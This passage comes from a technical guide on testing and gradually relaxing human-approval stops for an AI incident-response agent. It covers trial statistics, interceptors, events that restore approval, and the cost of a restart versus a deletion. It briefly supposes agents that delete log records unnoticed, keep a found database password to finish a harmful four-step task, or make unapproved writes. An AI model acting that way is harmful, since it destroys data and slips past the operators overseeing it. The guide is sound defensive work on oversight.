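The trials also have to be independent. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that repeated attempts at one task do not simply count as independent trials. Suppose the payments team runs 30 different incidents ten times each. If the correlation between runs of the same incident is *r*, the 300 runs count as about 300 ÷ (1 + 9*r*) independent trials. With *r* at 0.5, that is 55 trials and an upper bound of about 5.5%. The team can't estimate *r* from a record without failures, so adding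 new incidents is safer than repeating old ones.

The bound applies only to the conditions of the test, however many trials there are. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, lists two requirements besides sample size: the test cases must represent those the system will meet in use, and success must carry over to cases outside the test. If every trial involves a short session with one model and a small database, 300 clean trials are weak evidence about a long session in which compaction removes an instruction, and they do not cover a new version of the model.

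A trial counts as clean only if someone would have noticed a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical reviewers who find no reported harm to ask how thoroughly, and for how long, the researchers looked for it. If an agent deletes log records, people may not notice until an audit weeks later, so the team can't count the deletion as harmless the next morning.

Another assumption is that each trial gives the agent as many chances as it would have in use. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider a harmful four-step task and a test in which the agent fails all ten attempts at each step. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, these results support the claim that the risk of it completing the task stays below 1% over 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, they support that claim over only 10 attempts.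 An agent that has found a database password still has it after the next command fails, so the smaller number is the safer guide.

The scripted tests provide much more evidence about the boundary than ordinary runs do. In Kaur's illustration, one test exposes a fault 90% of the time in an unsafe system and gives a false alarm 10% of the time in a safe one. Passing that test once provides about as much evidence as 4,400 clean trials when the failure occurs once in a thousand trials. The team should therefore test the stops with scripts and use its long series of trials to assess the agent's judgement.

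### Relaxing a stop in three stages

Once the boundary holds, a team can consider letting one type of write through without approval. It should do this in stages:

1. **Record proposals without running them.** The agent investigates real incidents and the interceptor stores each proposed write. An engineer repairs the fault in the usual way, and the team later compares the two.
2. **Require approval.** The executor runs what the operator approves. The team now learns whether the repairs work, and can measure the unsafe and legitimate approval rates.
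3. **Automate one narrow action.** The action should be reversible or have a small, known worst case. It also needs a limit on how often it runs and a plan for what happens if it fails.

Google follows a similar path, according to Papapanagiotou and colleagues. An agent starts with human approval and moves beyond this stage only in specific scenarios, after sustained and statistically significant success on incidents whose answers human experts have verified. The nightly tests count a repair as correct only if every parameter matches, so a suggestion to "roll back" fails unless it names the right program and version.

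The records from the first two stages are less informative than they look. In *AGENT-RISK*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) study how much an organisation can learn from existing logs before it changes an agent's rules. A stricter stop is fairly easy to assess because the old log shows which actions it would have caught, but a looser one is much harder because the log doesn't show what the stopped actions would have done. Counting only approved restarts would also make the agent look better than it is, since the operator has already removed some of the bad ones. The team should run the refused proposals on a copy of the system, or count each refusal as a failure.

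Saving the state of the test system at each stop means those extra runs need fewer agent calls. In one experiment, Zhao, Xu and colleagues could not decide from 7,200 logged runs whether to adopt either of two rules that refuse a risky call and let the agent try again. When they reran only the affected cases from saved states, they reached the same decisions as a live test while making half as many agent calls.

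### When the stop comes back

The team should decide in advance which events restore the confirmation point, because nobody will want to add it back during an outage.

| Event | What needs approval again |
|---|---|
| The model, its instructions, the runtime or a tool changes | The automated action, until the team repeats the trials |
| Credentials or the approval policy change | The automated action, until the team repeats the path tests |
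| An unapproved write appears on any path | Every write, until the team has closed the path |
| The automated action fails or reaches its limit | That action, for the rest of the incident and until someone has reviewed it |
| Monitoring data are missing or contradictory | Any action whose conditions depend on them |

The interceptor can detect many of these changes by storing the model's version and a hash of the tool definitions with each standing permission, and it can suspend the permission when either changes. This won't catch everything. Microsoft found that a tool server could silently expand what it offered after the team had connected it, and that the protocol had no way to detect this. A company may also update a model without changing its name, which Zhao, Xu and colleagues say can make the old logs unrepresentative. The team should therefore run a fixed set of past incidents every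 night and restore the stop if the proposals change noticeably.

A new model doesn't always require a full set of new trials. The team can run it on the recorded inputs from earlier incidents and check where it acts differently from the old model. Zhao, Xu and colleagues show that, if the settings are fixed and nothing else has changed, the old results still hold for cases where both models act exactly the same. The other cases need new runs.

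### The restart and the deletion

The rule for when to ask gives different results for the payments team's two writes if, as before, the operator catches half of the mistakes, a request takes $5 of their time, and each minute of failed payments costs $100.

A mistaken restart costs about $900. After 30 clean trials, the chance of a mistake could be as high as 10%, so asking the operator first saves at most $45 on average. Asking is worthwhile only if the operator answers within 24 seconds. After 300 clean trials, asking saves at most $4.50 on average, which is less than the cost of the operator's time, even if the operator answers immediately. The team can automate the restart after 30 varied trials, within the limits of its standing permission.

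Nobody can undo a restart, so the failure plan has to limit the damage. Before restarting the service, the executor lists the payments in progress so that the team can retry them. Five minutes after the restart, it checks whether payments are going through. If they aren't, it calls the operator instead of restarting the service again.

A wrong deletion costs $50,000. After 300 clean trials, asking for confirmation still prevents an expected loss of up to $250 per deletion, and waiting until morning costs almost nothing once the disk is larger. Getting that expected loss below $5 would require showing that the chance of a mistake is under 0.02%, which would take 15,000 clean trials. The team will never see that many independent incidents of this kind, so the deletion should stay at the second stage.

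The team could automate copying the rows to other storage, since someone can delete an unneeded copy. It would also learn more from testing the restore than from running more trials. If a tested restore cut the cost of a wrong deletion to $1,000, then after 300 clean trials asking would prevent a loss of at most $5, about what the operator's time costs.
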